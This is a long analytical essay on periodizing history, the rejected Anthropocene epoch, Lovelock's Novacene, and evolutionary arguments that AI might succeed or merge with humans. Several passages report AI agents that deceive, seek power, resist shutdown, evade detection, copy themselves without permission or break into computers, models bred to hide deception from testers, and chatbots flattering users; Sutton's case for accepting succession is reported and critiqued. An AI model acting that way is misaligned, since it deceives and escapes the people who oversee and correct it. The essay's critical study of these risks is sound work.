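World historians need boundaries that hold across many societies, so they need a theory of what connects those societies. Bentley, in *Cross-Cultural Interactions and Periodization in World History*, chose contact between peoples through mass migration, imperial conquest and long-distance trade. He used it to sketch six periods, but conceded that no such scheme could cover the whole world for all of time. Green (1995), in *Periodizing world history*, found no satisfactory theory of change that would tie all of world history together, so he settled for an eclectic scheme of four epochs, with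 breaks at roughly 1000 BC, AD 400–600 and 1492. Someone who thinks that trade drives history will put the breaks in different places from someone who thinks that technology does, even if they agree on when every event happened. Framings of the transition claim also differ in what they think drives history, which is one reason why they put the end of the human era at such different points.

A more radical complaint is that historians impose periods on people who knew nothing about them. No one in 1200 thought they were living in the Middle Ages, since the name makes sense only in comparison with later times. According to the publisher's account of *Must We Divide History Into Periods?* (Le Goff, 2015), the idea of the Renaissance as a distinct period arose only in the nineteenth century. Le Goff, a French medievalist, thought the Renaissance was the last phase of a long Middle Ages.

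He defends dividing history into periods, but argues in the book's conclusion, *Periodization and Globalization*, that they must correspond to the lives people actually lived. He also thought that there have been few if any genuine revolutions, and that periods are typically long, with phases of significant change that fall short of a new epoch. The historian Daniel Woolf defends periods on different grounds in *Periodization*. He grants that their boundaries are porous and partly arbitrary, and that to use a name such as "the Enlightenment" is to prejudge the period. But he thinks people cannot do without periods, because they also understand their own lives in periods, and anyone who abolishes one period ends up creating another.

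The complaint applies even more strongly to people who announce the end of the human era. Unlike historians, who impose a period afterwards and know what followed it, they have to guess whether the change will last. According to Le Goff, most phases of rapid change turn out to be episodes within longer periods.

### The Anthropocene proposal

In 2000 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen proposed that humans had pushed the Earth out of the Holocene, the epoch that began 11,700 years ago as the last ice age ended. He called the new interval the Anthropocene. He thought it had begun with industrialisation in the late eighteenth century, and that any more precise date would be arbitrary.

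The rules of stratigraphy, the study of rock layers and their order in time, require a new unit of the geological time scale to have a precise boundary that applies worldwide. Geologists usually fix this boundary with a "golden spike", a point in one deposit where a signal appears that they can also find elsewhere. Berliner Zeitung's *Das Menschenzeitalter* gives the example of the end of the Cretaceous, 66 million years ago, where the signal is a layer rich in the metal iridium. Scientists trace this layer to the asteroid that struck the Gulf of Mexico.

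Four bodies took part in the decision, each answering to the one above (University of Vermont, 2024). The International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS) is at the top, followed by the International Commission on Stratigraphy and then the Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy, which deals with the last 2.6 million years. The subcommission set up the fourth body, the Anthropocene Working Group, in 2009 to examine the evidence. In 2016 a majority of the working group voted that the Anthropocene was geologically real, and the group then had to find a spike for it.

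The group compared twelve sites and chose Crawford Lake in Ontario. The lake is small but 29 metres deep, and its sediment preserves a separate layer for each year, according to TRT World's *Humans' impact on Earth created new epoch in 50s, Anthropocene*. The group used plutonium from nuclear weapons tests as its main marker and put the boundary at 1952, when the first thermonuclear explosion scattered plutonium around the world. The same sediments contain fly ash from burning fossil fuels, microplastics and pesticides. The proposed epoch took up only the top 10 to 15 centimetres of the lake bed, according to the Botanical Institute of Barcelona's *The proposal for the 'Anthropocene' as a new geological epoch* (2024).

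The group chose the mid-twentieth century because population, energy use, trade and pollution began to rise steeply around then, a change researchers call the Great Acceleration. The group's critics could point to many earlier turning points in the human effect on the planet.

| Turning point | What changed | Who pointed to it |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 years ago | People were already influencing their natural surroundings | Philip Gibbard, geologist |
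| From about 12,000 years ago | Farming began, at different times in different regions | Jan Piotrowski, geologist |
| About 1500 | Europeans colonised the Americas, and plants, animals and diseases crossed the Atlantic | Erle Ellis, ecologist |
| 1712 | Thomas Newcomen's steam engine put coal to work | James Lovelock |
| Late eighteenth century | Industry began to burn fossil fuels on a large scale | Paul Crutzen |
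| 1952 | Thermonuclear tests spread plutonium worldwide | Anthropocene Working Group |

The working group submitted its proposal in late October 2023. It needed 60 per cent support in each of three committees, according to Zhong's (2024) New York Times report, *Are We in the 'Anthropocene,' the Human Age?* It failed in the first, the Quaternary subcommission, which voted 12 to 4 against it in February and early March 2024, with two abstentions, though the IUGS statement *The Anthropocene* records three. The commission's executive and 15 of the 17 subcommission chairs accepted the vote, and IUGS ratified the rejection on 20 March.

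Some members objected that a start in 1952 left out most of the history, including farming and the industrial revolution. Others thought that an epoch shorter than a human lifetime did not belong on a scale whose units span thousands or millions of years. Another objection was that human effects had reached different places at different times, so no single date could represent them all. Liping Zhou and Adele Bertini, who ran the ballot, later published their reasons in a journal. According to Berliner Zeitung, they argued mainly that the rise in plutonium records only a passing phase of weapons testing.

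This last objection is weaker than it looks, because the iridium layer also records a brief event. Geologists use that layer because it is easy to find and coincides with a change that lasted. The case for a new epoch depends on whether the other changes of the mid-twentieth century last, and seventy years is too short a time to be certain. Renato de Almeida, a sedimentary geologist, made this point to the earth-science magazine Eos, saying that geologists defined all the other epochs in retrospect and that nobody knows what the planet will do next. He added that the Holocene has plainly not ended, because its animals and plants are still here.

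Jan Zalasiewicz and Martin Head, the subcommission's chair and vice-chair, who both supported the proposal, declared that the vote broke the commission's statutes and asked IUGS to begin annulling it. Their report is reprinted in Climate & Capitalism's *'Grave violation'* (2024). IUGS says that the two had stood aside from running the discussion because of a possible conflict of interest, and that the organisers extended the discussion by a month to meet their objections. Head told Eos that the working group had no chance to revise its proposal after the discussion, as is customary, and so could not include new results.

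The dispute resumed in 2026, when Georg Schäfer of the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology and his colleagues claimed that eleven of the sixteen members who voted for or against had served more than twelve years and so had no right to vote. Schäfer accepts that IUGS could legitimately reject the proposal, but his main complaint, in Alto Adige's *Braccio di ferro sull'Antropocene, la bocciatura fu irregolare*, is that it never published an adequate scientific justification. If he is right about the voters, the result is weaker evidence of what qualified geologists think. But annulling the vote would not create an epoch, since the proposal would still have to win 60 per cent support three times.

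### An event instead of an epoch

Gibbard and several colleagues had already suggested calling the Anthropocene an event. Geologists use the word for transformations such as the Great Oxidation Event, when oxygen built up in the atmosphere more than two billion years ago. An event does not appear on the official time scale, no committee has to approve its start, and it can begin at different times in different places. Farming, colonisation, factories and bomb tests could therefore all be part of one long event, and geologists would not have to declare the Holocene over.

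Ellis had served on the working group from its beginning but resigned in 2023 because he thought its narrow definition would damage public understanding. Writing in The Conversation, he argued that tying the human age to nuclear fallout would obscure thousands of years of earlier change. Head objects that the event mixes social criteria with geological ones and will always be open to reinterpretation. He has a point, since a category that covers both a prehistoric hunting ground and a hydrogen bomb does little to explain what was different about the 1950s. Leaders of the working group insist that the 1950s were different. In *Anthropocene was rejected as geological epoch*, a September 2026 article in Hindustan Times, they cite over a hundred lines of evidence from the twelve sites that the Earth changed as a connected system at that time.

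Neither side denies the human impact. Ellis called the evidence for it overwhelming, and IUGS (2024) described "Anthropocene" as "an invaluable descriptor of human impact on the Earth system" in the letter that approved the rejection. In a later *Nature* article, some of the proposal's supporters urged people to treat the Anthropocene as a de facto epoch, according to the University of Notre Dame's *ND Expert Julia Adeney Thomas*.

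Claims of a large effect and of a new period therefore need separate evidence. Establishing an effect requires measuring the world before and after, while establishing a period also requires showing that the old arrangements have ended, that the new ones will last, and that the boundary between them holds widely enough to be useful. The working group made a strong case for the effect, but its proposed boundary was rejected.

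The same distinction applies to machines. A jump in output, even one that a statistical test confirmed as a break in the growth series, would be a large effect but would not show that a human era had ended. That would also require evidence that humans had lost their dominance and that the loss was likely to last. The proposed machine era also has less time behind it than the seventy-year epoch that geologists rejected. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made large language models widely known, appeared only in November 2022.

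Still, the transition claim does not have to meet a geologist's standard. Historians accept transitions between eras that take a century, and they don't reject the industrial revolution because it reached Japan later than Britain. Official recognition can also lag well behind use. As Almeida pointed out, geologists had used "Quaternary" as a period name for decades before the commission formally approved it in 2009. The claim about machines could be true as history even if the change leaves a usable line in the rocks only much later, or never.

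### Lovelock's Novacene

In 2019, Lovelock published *Novacene*, written with the journalist Bryan Appleyard. Lovelock was already famous for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps the Earth habitable. *Novacene* predicts that the Anthropocene will give way to an age of electronic life. Lovelock calls these new forms of life cyborgs, though he means entirely electronic beings.

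Lovelock sets his boundaries by what life does with sunlight. Plants turn it into chemical energy. Newcomen's engine burned coal to turn ancient sunlight into mechanical work, so Lovelock dates the Anthropocene from 1712, 240 years earlier than the working group did. The engine spread because it was profitable, and he expected the market to drive the next change as well. That change is the Novacene, in which machines turn sunlight into information and begin to design their own successors.

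Lovelock expected electronic life to think far faster than people. A signal travels about a million times faster along a wire than along a nerve, and he guessed that the practical advantage would be about ten thousand times. Such beings might see people much as people see plants. But signal speed alone does not determine how fast something thinks, because a brain makes up for slow nerves by running an enormous number of them at once. Many problems also cannot be solved by thinking alone. One of Lovelock's examples is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself. It could play millions of games because the rules were fully known and each game took very little time. A machine studying how a forest responds to drought would have to wait for the forest to respond. Lovelock's premise is therefore plausible for calculation and design, but much less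 so for work that depends on experiments or construction.

He also expected these beings to become the leading form of life, since they could deliberately correct their faults and improve themselves, while natural selection depends on helpful mutations arising by chance. His comparison with plants weakens this claim, because plants do not think, yet they make up most of the mass of living things and nearly every animal depends on them for food. Electronic beings would similarly depend on mines, chip factories and power stations, all of which people now run. Faster thought might help them take over that work, but they would still have to do it. It is also unclear whether they would count as life, since a bacterium rebuilds itself from materials around it, while a computer needs a technician to replace a burnt-out chip.

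Lovelock's most distinctive premise is that the machines will keep the planet cool because they need to. The sun is slowly getting brighter, and he believed that organic life helps to hold the temperature down. Overheating would harm machines too, so they would need to preserve organic life. That might include humans, perhaps as pets. His optimism depends on this premise, because neither speed nor leadership would make the machines treat other life well.

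Most scientists rejected the Gaia hypothesis, according to Monthly Review's *Has the Anthropocene been canceled?*, although its popularity encouraged them to study the planet as a whole. The standard biological objection is that selection favours organisms that outbreed their rivals, and planets do not breed, so nothing would select for a well-regulated one. Lovelock answered with Daisyworld, a computer model he built with Andrew Watson, in which dark daisies absorb heat and pale ones reflect it. As the model's sun brightens, the pale daisies spread, which keeps the temperature fairly steady. The model shows that life could regulate a planet without aiming to, but not that life on Earth does so. Machines could cool the planet on purpose even if the Gaia hypothesis is false, but Lovelock needs it, or something like it, to show that they would have to keep organic life to do so.

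Even if they did have to, they might not work together to meet that shared need. People need a stable climate and have known for decades that burning fossil fuels disrupts it, but they keep burning them, partly because each country gets the benefit of its own fuel and shares the harm with everyone else. Machines with rival owners or separate goals would face the same problem. Lovelock's argument works better for a single machine, or for a group that can enforce agreements.

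The weakest step in the argument is the inference that machines that need a cool planet would keep humans alive. Plants and microbes take carbon dioxide out of the air, while people have been adding it. A machine that wanted only to stay cool might keep the forests but not the humans, or it might put mirrors in orbit and do without the forests too. It would also have little reason to hurry, since the sun's output rises by only about a tenth in a billion years.

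The Novacene has a geological name but is better read as a forecast. It has no reference site, worldwide marker or agreed date, all of which the Anthropocene's supporters spent fifteen years working to establish. Gibbard told Eos that geologists deal only with the past, so they could not have considered the Novacene even if it had all three.

### A name for constant change

In *The new Geological Age that never was*, the physicist Orfeu Bertolami (2026) takes the failed vote as a sign that the method does not suit the present. He argues that people now change the planet so much faster than nature does that no single set of layers can represent the result. Each wave of technology leaves its own debris. Discarded computers will form one distinctive layer and worn-out renewable-energy equipment another, with more rare metals in the decades after that. Geologists would therefore need a series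 of profiles, one for each phase. He suggests calling the present the Transientocene because rapid change is its only constant feature.

AI is one part of this case. Bertolami calls its emergence an undeniable landmark and discusses Lovelock's Novacene, but he is less hopeful than Lovelock. He fears that machines could replace human workers altogether, whereas earlier technologies replaced older tools. He also expects machines to draw energy away from other uses, and proposes a limit on their share of the world's supply. If he is right about energy, machines could put more strain on the climate long before any of them try to cool the planet.

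In his argument about layers, Bertolami expects more of a golden spike than geologists do. A spike has to mark where a unit begins, not represent everything that happens within it. The iridium layer, for example, marks the start of a 43-million-year period without recording what happened during the rest of it. Rapid change after 1952 therefore does not rule out 1952 as a boundary, although it makes it harder to know whether the boundary will seem important later. Bertolami also describes the Anthropocene as a transition from the stable Holocene to a much hotter state. That would make the present more like a long boundary than a period, which fits the event proposal better than a new name on the time scale.

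A layer of discarded computers would record only physical impact, because circuit boards would look much the same whether people had used the machines as tools or taken orders from them.

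## Machines as the next stage of evolution

Natural selection can replace one kind of living thing with another without anyone planning it, and writers since Butler have used this idea to make two arguments about machines. The succession argument is that machines vary, multiply and compete, so the fitter machines will displace humans as humans displaced other species. The other argument is that AI is a major evolutionary transition, an event like the origin of complex cells or of insect colonies. In the narrower sense that many biologists now prefer, a major transition would join humans and machines in a new kind of individual instead of replacing humans.

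### The argument for succession

The roboticist Hans Moravec set out the succession argument in *Mind Children* (1988). He borrowed an idea from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that the first things on Earth to reproduce were clay crystals. On this theory, carbon-based molecules began as useful additions to the crystals and later reproduced without them. Moravec thought machines would likewise come to do without people. Culture had always depended on human brains to pass from one generation to the next, but he thought this would end once machines could carry and improve it themselves. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, by 2038.

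In *Robot* (1999) he wrote that when a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years, and that superior robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market. The fossil evidence fits this account less well than he supposed. Francisco Prevosti and colleagues (2013) found that South America's marsupial-like predators had been declining before their northern counterparts arrived in large numbers. Opossums also spread north from South America, and now live as far north as Canada.

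Hendrycks (2023), the director of the Center for AI Safety, makes a more careful version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise decide which systems survive, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish and have no motivation to cooperate with humans. He adds that it would not be enough for some developers to build altruistic AIs, because less altruistic ones would outcompete them.

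He illustrates this with companies that give their agents different limits. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent may rarely break the law, but it has more options and will do better whenever a crime would be profitable. Other companies copy the more successful agents. Over time the successful agents also come to deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off, because each of these helps them reach their goals.

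*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, calls a trait "selfish" if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps engineers build more intelligent but less understandable AIs counts as selfish, even if it only did what they asked. A machine can be selfish in this sense without wanting anything, like the genes biologists call selfish. Hendrycks's conclusion that such a machine would have no motivation to cooperate does not follow, because it is a claim about what the machine is trying to do and needs separate evidence.

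### Whether AI systems evolve

Natural selection needs individuals that differ, offspring that resemble their parents, and differences that affect how many offspring each individual leaves. AI systems clearly differ, since companies train many models and users can turn one model into thousands of different agents by giving it different instructions and tools.

AI models also inherit traits from earlier models. A model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a computer can copy these exactly. Developers retrain copies for new purposes and use the output of old models to train new ones. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary points out, improvements that one version acquires can pass straight to the next, which rarely happens in animals.

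*Self-Concern Across Scales* contains the opposite claim, that AI agents undergo no heritable mutation and that fitness does not apply to them, since designers choose the criteria even when a program simulates evolution. The claim about mutation is too strong, because a change to a model's weights passes to every copy of it. The point about designers is harder to answer, and the Price equation, which the American theorist George Price published in 1970, shows why it matters:

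Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is a trait, such as willingness to break rules, w is the number of copies that each individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term on the right measures selection, the extent to which individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second measures how much the copies differ from their parents. This second term is small in most animals but can be large in AI, because developers change models between versions.

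Suppose that half of all agents cut corners, and that each of these leaves 1.2 copies for every copy that an honest agent leaves. Corner-cutters will then make up about 55 per cent of the next generation. But if developers retrain a fifth of the corner-cutting copies to be honest, the share falls to about 44 per cent. If they do this every generation, the trait dies out even though selection favours it throughout. In this example, retraining more than one in six of the corner-cutting copies is enough. Hendrycks's argument therefore requires selection to spread selfishness faster than correction removes it. In his scenario, this happens when AIs take over the development of new AIs, after which the intentions of the original human designers quickly become irrelevant.

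Hendrycks also argues that AI could evolve extremely fast, since the number of generations matters more than the number of years, and millions or billions of AI generations might pass in a human lifetime. Programs could be copied that quickly, but selection also depends on how well each variant does, which can take longer to emerge. Events in the outside world would limit the speed of this process, as they would limit Lovelock's fast-thinking machines. If a program runs a business, for example, it may take a year to see whether customers stay.

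One biological objection is that computers cannot succeed humans until they can reproduce completely without human help. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* recalls a meeting at which the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans, and rejects their view for this reason. Some machines can now meet part of the requirement for independent reproduction. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into computers to do so.

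Those systems still ran on chips that people had made and powered. A system can evolve while depending on another, as a virus does when it uses its host's cells to reproduce. But this dependence limits how far machines could replace people, because machines that displaced the people they still relied on would die out, like a virus that killed all its hosts.

### Breeding or wild evolution

If AI systems form an evolving population, it matters who decides which ones multiply. Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with pigeons and other domestic animals because breeders had already shown how much selection could do. Most AI systems today resemble domestic animals more than wild ones, because people choose which systems are copied.

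| Population | Who or what makes the copies | What decides which ones multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Wild rabbits | The rabbits | Food, predators, disease and mates |
| Dairy cattle | The cattle, when farmers let them | Farmers, mainly by milk yield |
| Commercial AI models | Developers and customers | Developers' tests and buyers' choices |
| AI that copies itself without permission | The AI | Available computers and people's efforts to remove it |

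Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew a similar distinction in an earlier 2026 paper. In "breeder" scenarios humans set the criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection comes from an open environment, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. They accept that breeder-like control would make a catastrophe less likely, according to Stuff South Africa. In a letter whose title describes present systems as "domesticated, not feral", the philosopher Maarten Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but replied that they had overstated how close such evolution is.

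Müller and colleagues reply that breeding can go wrong too. Testers can evaluate a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss a fault that causes a rare disaster. Generations of rice farmers had a similar problem with weeds. They pulled up any barnyard grass they could recognise, so the surviving grass came to look like young rice. Developers who discard every model they catch deceiving them could likewise end up with models that deceive them in ways they do not notice. But breeding can also succeed. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes for friendliness towards people, and within a few decades his foxes behaved much like dogs. People have kept tame animals for thousands of years without understanding their brains.

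Even if buyers succeed in breeding AI agents by choosing among them, the agents will serve only their owners. Hendrycks's agent that avoids getting caught is useful to the company that runs it and harmful to other people. If it breaks the law to increase the company's profit, it is still serving the company, which is behaving badly. Selection by buyers could produce many agents like this, and they would do a lot of damage, but machines would become dominant only if agents spread against their owners' wishes.

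The succession argument also depends on two meanings of "fitter". Biologists call an organism fit if it leaves many offspring. More than twenty billion chickens are alive today because people like to eat them. In this sense the chicken is one of the fittest birds in history, but chickens have no power over people. AI systems could likewise spread to every office in the world without gaining power over people. To displace humans, they would also have to compete with humans for something and win.

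Müller and colleagues argue that AI which can already copy itself allows a transition to wild evolution, though they do not claim that this has begun. They also argue that governments should not wait for certainty when the stakes include the collapse of society. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show how close the transition is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that the breeder and ecosystem scenarios lack measurable thresholds. They want regulators to examine the whole system of agents around a model, since a harmless model could be part of a system that evolves. A natural threshold would be whether AI variants survive while people are trying to remove them. Ordinary malware already survives this way. The Conficker worm of 2008 stayed on many thousands of computers for years after engineers learned how to delete it, but people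 wrote each new version.

### The comparison with other animals

Humans came to dominate other animals without being stronger or faster, and many people conclude that a more intelligent machine would dominate humans. This assumes that intelligence made the difference. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that other animals have most of the abilities once thought unique to humans. Crows use tools, wolves follow another animal's gaze, and many species solve puzzle boxes. Humans do these things better, but it is not clear that any one ability accounts for human technology.

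Many anthropologists now explain human dominance by how societies work. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) describes two schools. One credits cumulative culture, which lets each generation start with what earlier ones learned, and the other credits the ability to cooperate in large groups of strangers. A lone human with no culture would not dominate a forest, however intelligent, so a lone superintelligence may also need more than intelligence to become dominant.

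This weakens the comparison with gorillas less than it might seem, because a language model trains on a large part of what humans have written. It therefore starts with much of their accumulated culture, and copies of it can work together. But humans still control the law courts, power stations and armies that this culture produced, whereas gorillas had nothing similar for humans to take over. Humans also build AI, can choose which systems are copied, and can read warnings about them. Gorillas had no such powers over humans. Humans may still not agree to use theirs over AI.

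The closest case in human evolution is also uncertain. Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of modern humans and disappeared after modern humans spread into Europe, but Mills and colleagues note that scientists still debate whether modern humans caused their extinction. People did hunt the great auk to extinction and destroy the habitats of many other species, while rats and pigeons have flourished in cities because they live on what people leave behind. A species' fate depends heavily on whether it needs the same things as its stronger neighbour. The comparison therefore leaves open what would happen to humans, since machines might need the same land and energy, or might operate more easily where people cannot live.

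A newcomer may also fail against an established rival even if it has the better design. Mills and colleagues describe how species already in place can keep others out. Once microbes that made oxygen were well established, they may have outcompeted any later rival before its chemistry had time to improve. However, two kinds of microbe that live on light do coexist, because one makes better use of scarce light and the other of scarce protein, so neither can take over everywhere. Humans are the established species relative to AI, and they own the places where it would have to grow. This advantage would shrink as humans put machines in charge of those places.

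### What counts as a major transition

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the idea of major transitions in a book and a paper in 1995. They defined them mainly as changes in how living things store and transmit information. They also noticed that after many of these transitions, things that had once reproduced independently could reproduce only as parts of something larger. Complex cells, for example, most likely began when a bacterium came to live inside another microbe, and neither partner's descendants can now reproduce without the other's.

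John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major transitions in evolution, from molecules gathering in compartments, through chromosomes, the genetic code, complex cells, sex, multicellular bodies and colonies, to human societies with language. Critics objected that the list lacked a unifying principle. Language, for example, changed how people passed on information but did not make them parts of a single reproducing body. Many biologists have therefore narrowed the term "major transition" to the appearance of a new kind of evolutionary individual, which natural selection can act on as a unit.

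AI could be a major transition under the older definition because it stores and copies knowledge in a new way. That would not make machines dominant, just as the invention of writing did not make books dominant. Under the narrower definition, AI would have to become part of something that reproduces as a whole. A machine species that only replaced humans would not qualify, just as a new predator on an island does not. Szathmáry, who helped coin the term, nevertheless warned that AI might "replace or at least dominate humans" in a new major transition, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. He may be right about the danger, but that outcome would not be a major transition under the narrower definition.

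The term "major transition" also sounds as if it ranks events by importance, which Mills and colleagues warn against. The narrower list includes colonies of naked mole-rats and the Portuguese man o' war, a floating colony that looks like a jellyfish. It leaves out the origin of humans and oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, which transformed the atmosphere. Whether AI is a major transition is therefore a separate question from how much it changes the world.

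### Rainey's merged individual

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey uses the narrower sense in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), which starts with two ways new individuals form. In a fraternal transition, relatives join, as when the descendants of one cell become a body. In an egalitarian transition, unrelated partners join, as when two kinds of microbe became the complex cell.

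Rainey thinks a fraternal transition for humans is very unlikely. Human societies vary and compete, but unlike beehives, they do not produce daughter societies that resemble them. He considers the replacement of one society by another an ecological process, like the grey squirrel's replacement of the red squirrel in parts of Britain. A tyrannical state could divide people into closed groups and let only the successful groups split and multiply, but individuals would have strong reasons to break the rules, and the system would collapse without constant policing.

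He thinks an egalitarian transition with AI would be much easier because of what he calls ecological scaffolding, in which surroundings can make a group reproduce before it can do so itself. His example is a pond where reeds stand apart from one another. Single cells settle on the reeds, and each grows into a mat that the reed holds at the water's surface. When a mat grows too heavy and dies, a cell from another mat settles on the empty reed and founds a new one that resembles its parent. The mats now vary, reproduce and inherit traits, but only because the reeds are spaced apart. Over many generations, selection should favour cells that make long-lived mats, and the mats may eventually reproduce without the reeds.

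Two of Rainey's colleagues, Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell, tested a simple scaffold with bacteria. They filled 60 wells of a plastic plate with equal numbers of two strains of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in whether they glowed green or red. An equal mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to yellow and discarded the other 30. They then took two samples of about 100 cells from each remaining community and used them to start 60 new ones. In a control, they chose the surviving communities at random.

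After 35 cycles, or 70 days, green cells had completely taken over the control because they grew slightly faster. The communities in the selected line were still yellow, so selection among communities had overcome selection among cells. But the experiment did not show the two strains becoming a single organism. Nothing tied red cells to green ones, and the yellow colour depended on the researchers' choices. The prediction that the partners would evolve ties of their own comes from mathematical models, in which such ties sometimes persisted after the scaffold was gone.

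Rainey then applies the same reasoning to people, who already pass on phones, subscriptions and apps to their children. He imagines a law that requires everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy its contents to their child's device. Each child would inherit genes and an AI shaped by the parents' use of it. If the pairing affected how many children people had, natural selection would act on the person and the device together. Over time, people might come to depend on the device as completely as it depends on them. Rainey accepts that people and hammers also evolved together, but thinks AI is different because it learns and responds to its user.

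He argues convincingly that such a law could create a new unit of selection, and the law would not be hard to write. His case that selection would then have much effect is weaker, because 35 human generations would take roughly nine hundred years. The larger problem is inheritance. Rainey argues that people and their gut microbes would evolve as a unit only if babies got the microbes from their mothers and acquired none from elsewhere. Present-day AI is far from meeting that condition. A company can update millions of devices overnight, so a child's AI would usually have more in common with a stranger's new device than with what the parents' device had learned.

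Rainey takes account of this in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). He now describes three routes, and says that current language models fit the one in which AI shapes human evolution without reproducing. One of the others would need AI lineages that reproduce and form partnerships with humans, and the other would need AI that passes reliably from parent to child. He also suggests that companies could become units of selection. If an AI held a firm's routines and knowledge, its owners could copy it to found new firms that resembled the old one. Restaurant chains already do something like this with manuals, and they open new branches far more often than human generations pass. Selection would favour the firms that copied best, and they might keep only the employees who followed the AI's routines.

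In each case, humans and machines would merge into one unit, so machines would not be ruling humans from outside. But the partners might not be equal. In the complex cell, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate. Having made AI would not protect them. He has no evidence that this is happening, and even the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, which presents his work with Michael Hochberg, describes the idea as speculative.

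Others doubt that humans are entering a major transition at all. Carmel and colleagues report that the biologist Daniel McShea, writing in the same journal issue as Rainey's 2023 paper, gave four reasons to think that such a transition has not happened, is not under way and is not likely soon.

### Humans and language models changing together

People and AI can influence each other's development without either reproducing. In *Rise of the humanbot*, Solé (2017) imagined a person with failing memory who lives for years with a robot that can hold a conversation. The robot would learn the person's past and remind them of it, until the two shared so many memories that it became hard to treat them as separate. He thought this far more likely than truly intelligent machines, which he expected evolutionary and structural constraints to prevent.

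*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) argues that people adapt their thinking to the language models they use, and that developers then train later models on the results. The paper compares this to Lamarckian evolution, in which parents pass on traits they acquired in life. The process could become Darwinian, and a major evolutionary transition, if AI gained genuine agency and evolved by itself. The paper defines agency as the ability to keep oneself in existence through one's own actions. Present AI has little, since engineers can pause, copy or restart it without loss. But viruses have hardly any agency and evolve very quickly, so whether AI can reproduce without permission may matter more.

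In their most original argument, Solé and colleagues focus on memes, the biologist Richard Dawkins's word for ideas, phrases and habits that spread by copying. Until recently memes needed human minds to vary and recombine. Language models can now do this cheaply and at great speed, so a meme could spread without suiting human interests. They propose a model of the process:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ − xᵢ Σⱼ Mⱼᵢ

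Here xᵢ is meme i's share of all text, fᵢ is how easily it spreads, f̄ is the average for all memes, and Mᵢⱼ is the rate at which meme j turns into meme i. A meme's share grows if it spreads more easily than average, or if other memes turn into it faster than it turns into them. A second equation tracks how strongly people and language models retain each meme. People forget memes faster than language models do, so the models could keep producing new variants of a phrase that has gone out of fashion.

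Solé and colleagues have not fitted the model to data. It measures only how common memes are, so it could show that AI changes which ideas spread, but not that AI controls people. They also think a stable merged individual is far from guaranteed. Such an individual would need a way to align the partners' incentives and suppress conflict, as earlier transitions did. Otherwise, people might come to depend on AI without gaining a reliable partner. Solé and colleagues cite cases in which chatbots flattered users and reinforced their delusions.

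### Predicting succession and approving of it

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, has predicted succession and defended it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable: no single authority can decide for humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will in time gain resources and power. He accepted that the successors might be enhanced humans rather than machines.

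None of these reasons depends on natural selection. Sutton contrasts humans, who reproduce without understanding how they work, with machines that people design. Most objections to an evolutionary argument therefore do not apply to his, but it has its own weaknesses. Humanity has no world government, yet nobody is known to have cloned a person in the thirty years since scientists cloned a sheep. The comparison with AI is limited, because a cloned person would bring little profit or military advantage, while AI offers a great deal of both. The final step is also doubtful among humans, because the most powerful people are seldom the most intelligent.

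In a 2023 talk, "AI Succession", Sutton urged people to prepare for this future, not resist it. Moravec had similarly written that people should regard the machines as their children and eventually bow out. Both views need a further premise about value, such as that intelligence is valuable whoever has it. Without such a premise, someone could accept all four of Sutton's reasons and still think the outcome a disaster.

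Hendrycks comes close to this position. He expects strong pressure towards selfish machines and thinks the result could be catastrophic, so he proposes designing AI agents' motivations carefully, limiting what the agents can do, and creating institutions that reward cooperation. These proposals make sense only if succession can be avoided.

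## Faster growth and the intelligence explosion

Vinge's version of the transition claim requires progress to become so fast that people can no longer keep up with it or control its results, but it does not require machines that reproduce. Economists have looked for signs of such an acceleration in estimates of world output that go back to the Stone Age. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued that a machine able to design better machines would cause one. Their argument could be correct even if economists found no sign of acceleration in the historical record, and growth could accelerate without any machine becoming much more intelligent than a person.

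### Hanson's growth modes

Economic growth has sped up at least twice in the last ten thousand years, with farming and again with industry. Hanson (1998), an economist at George Mason University, asked in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* what would follow if growth sped up again in a similar way. He divided history into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady exponential rate.

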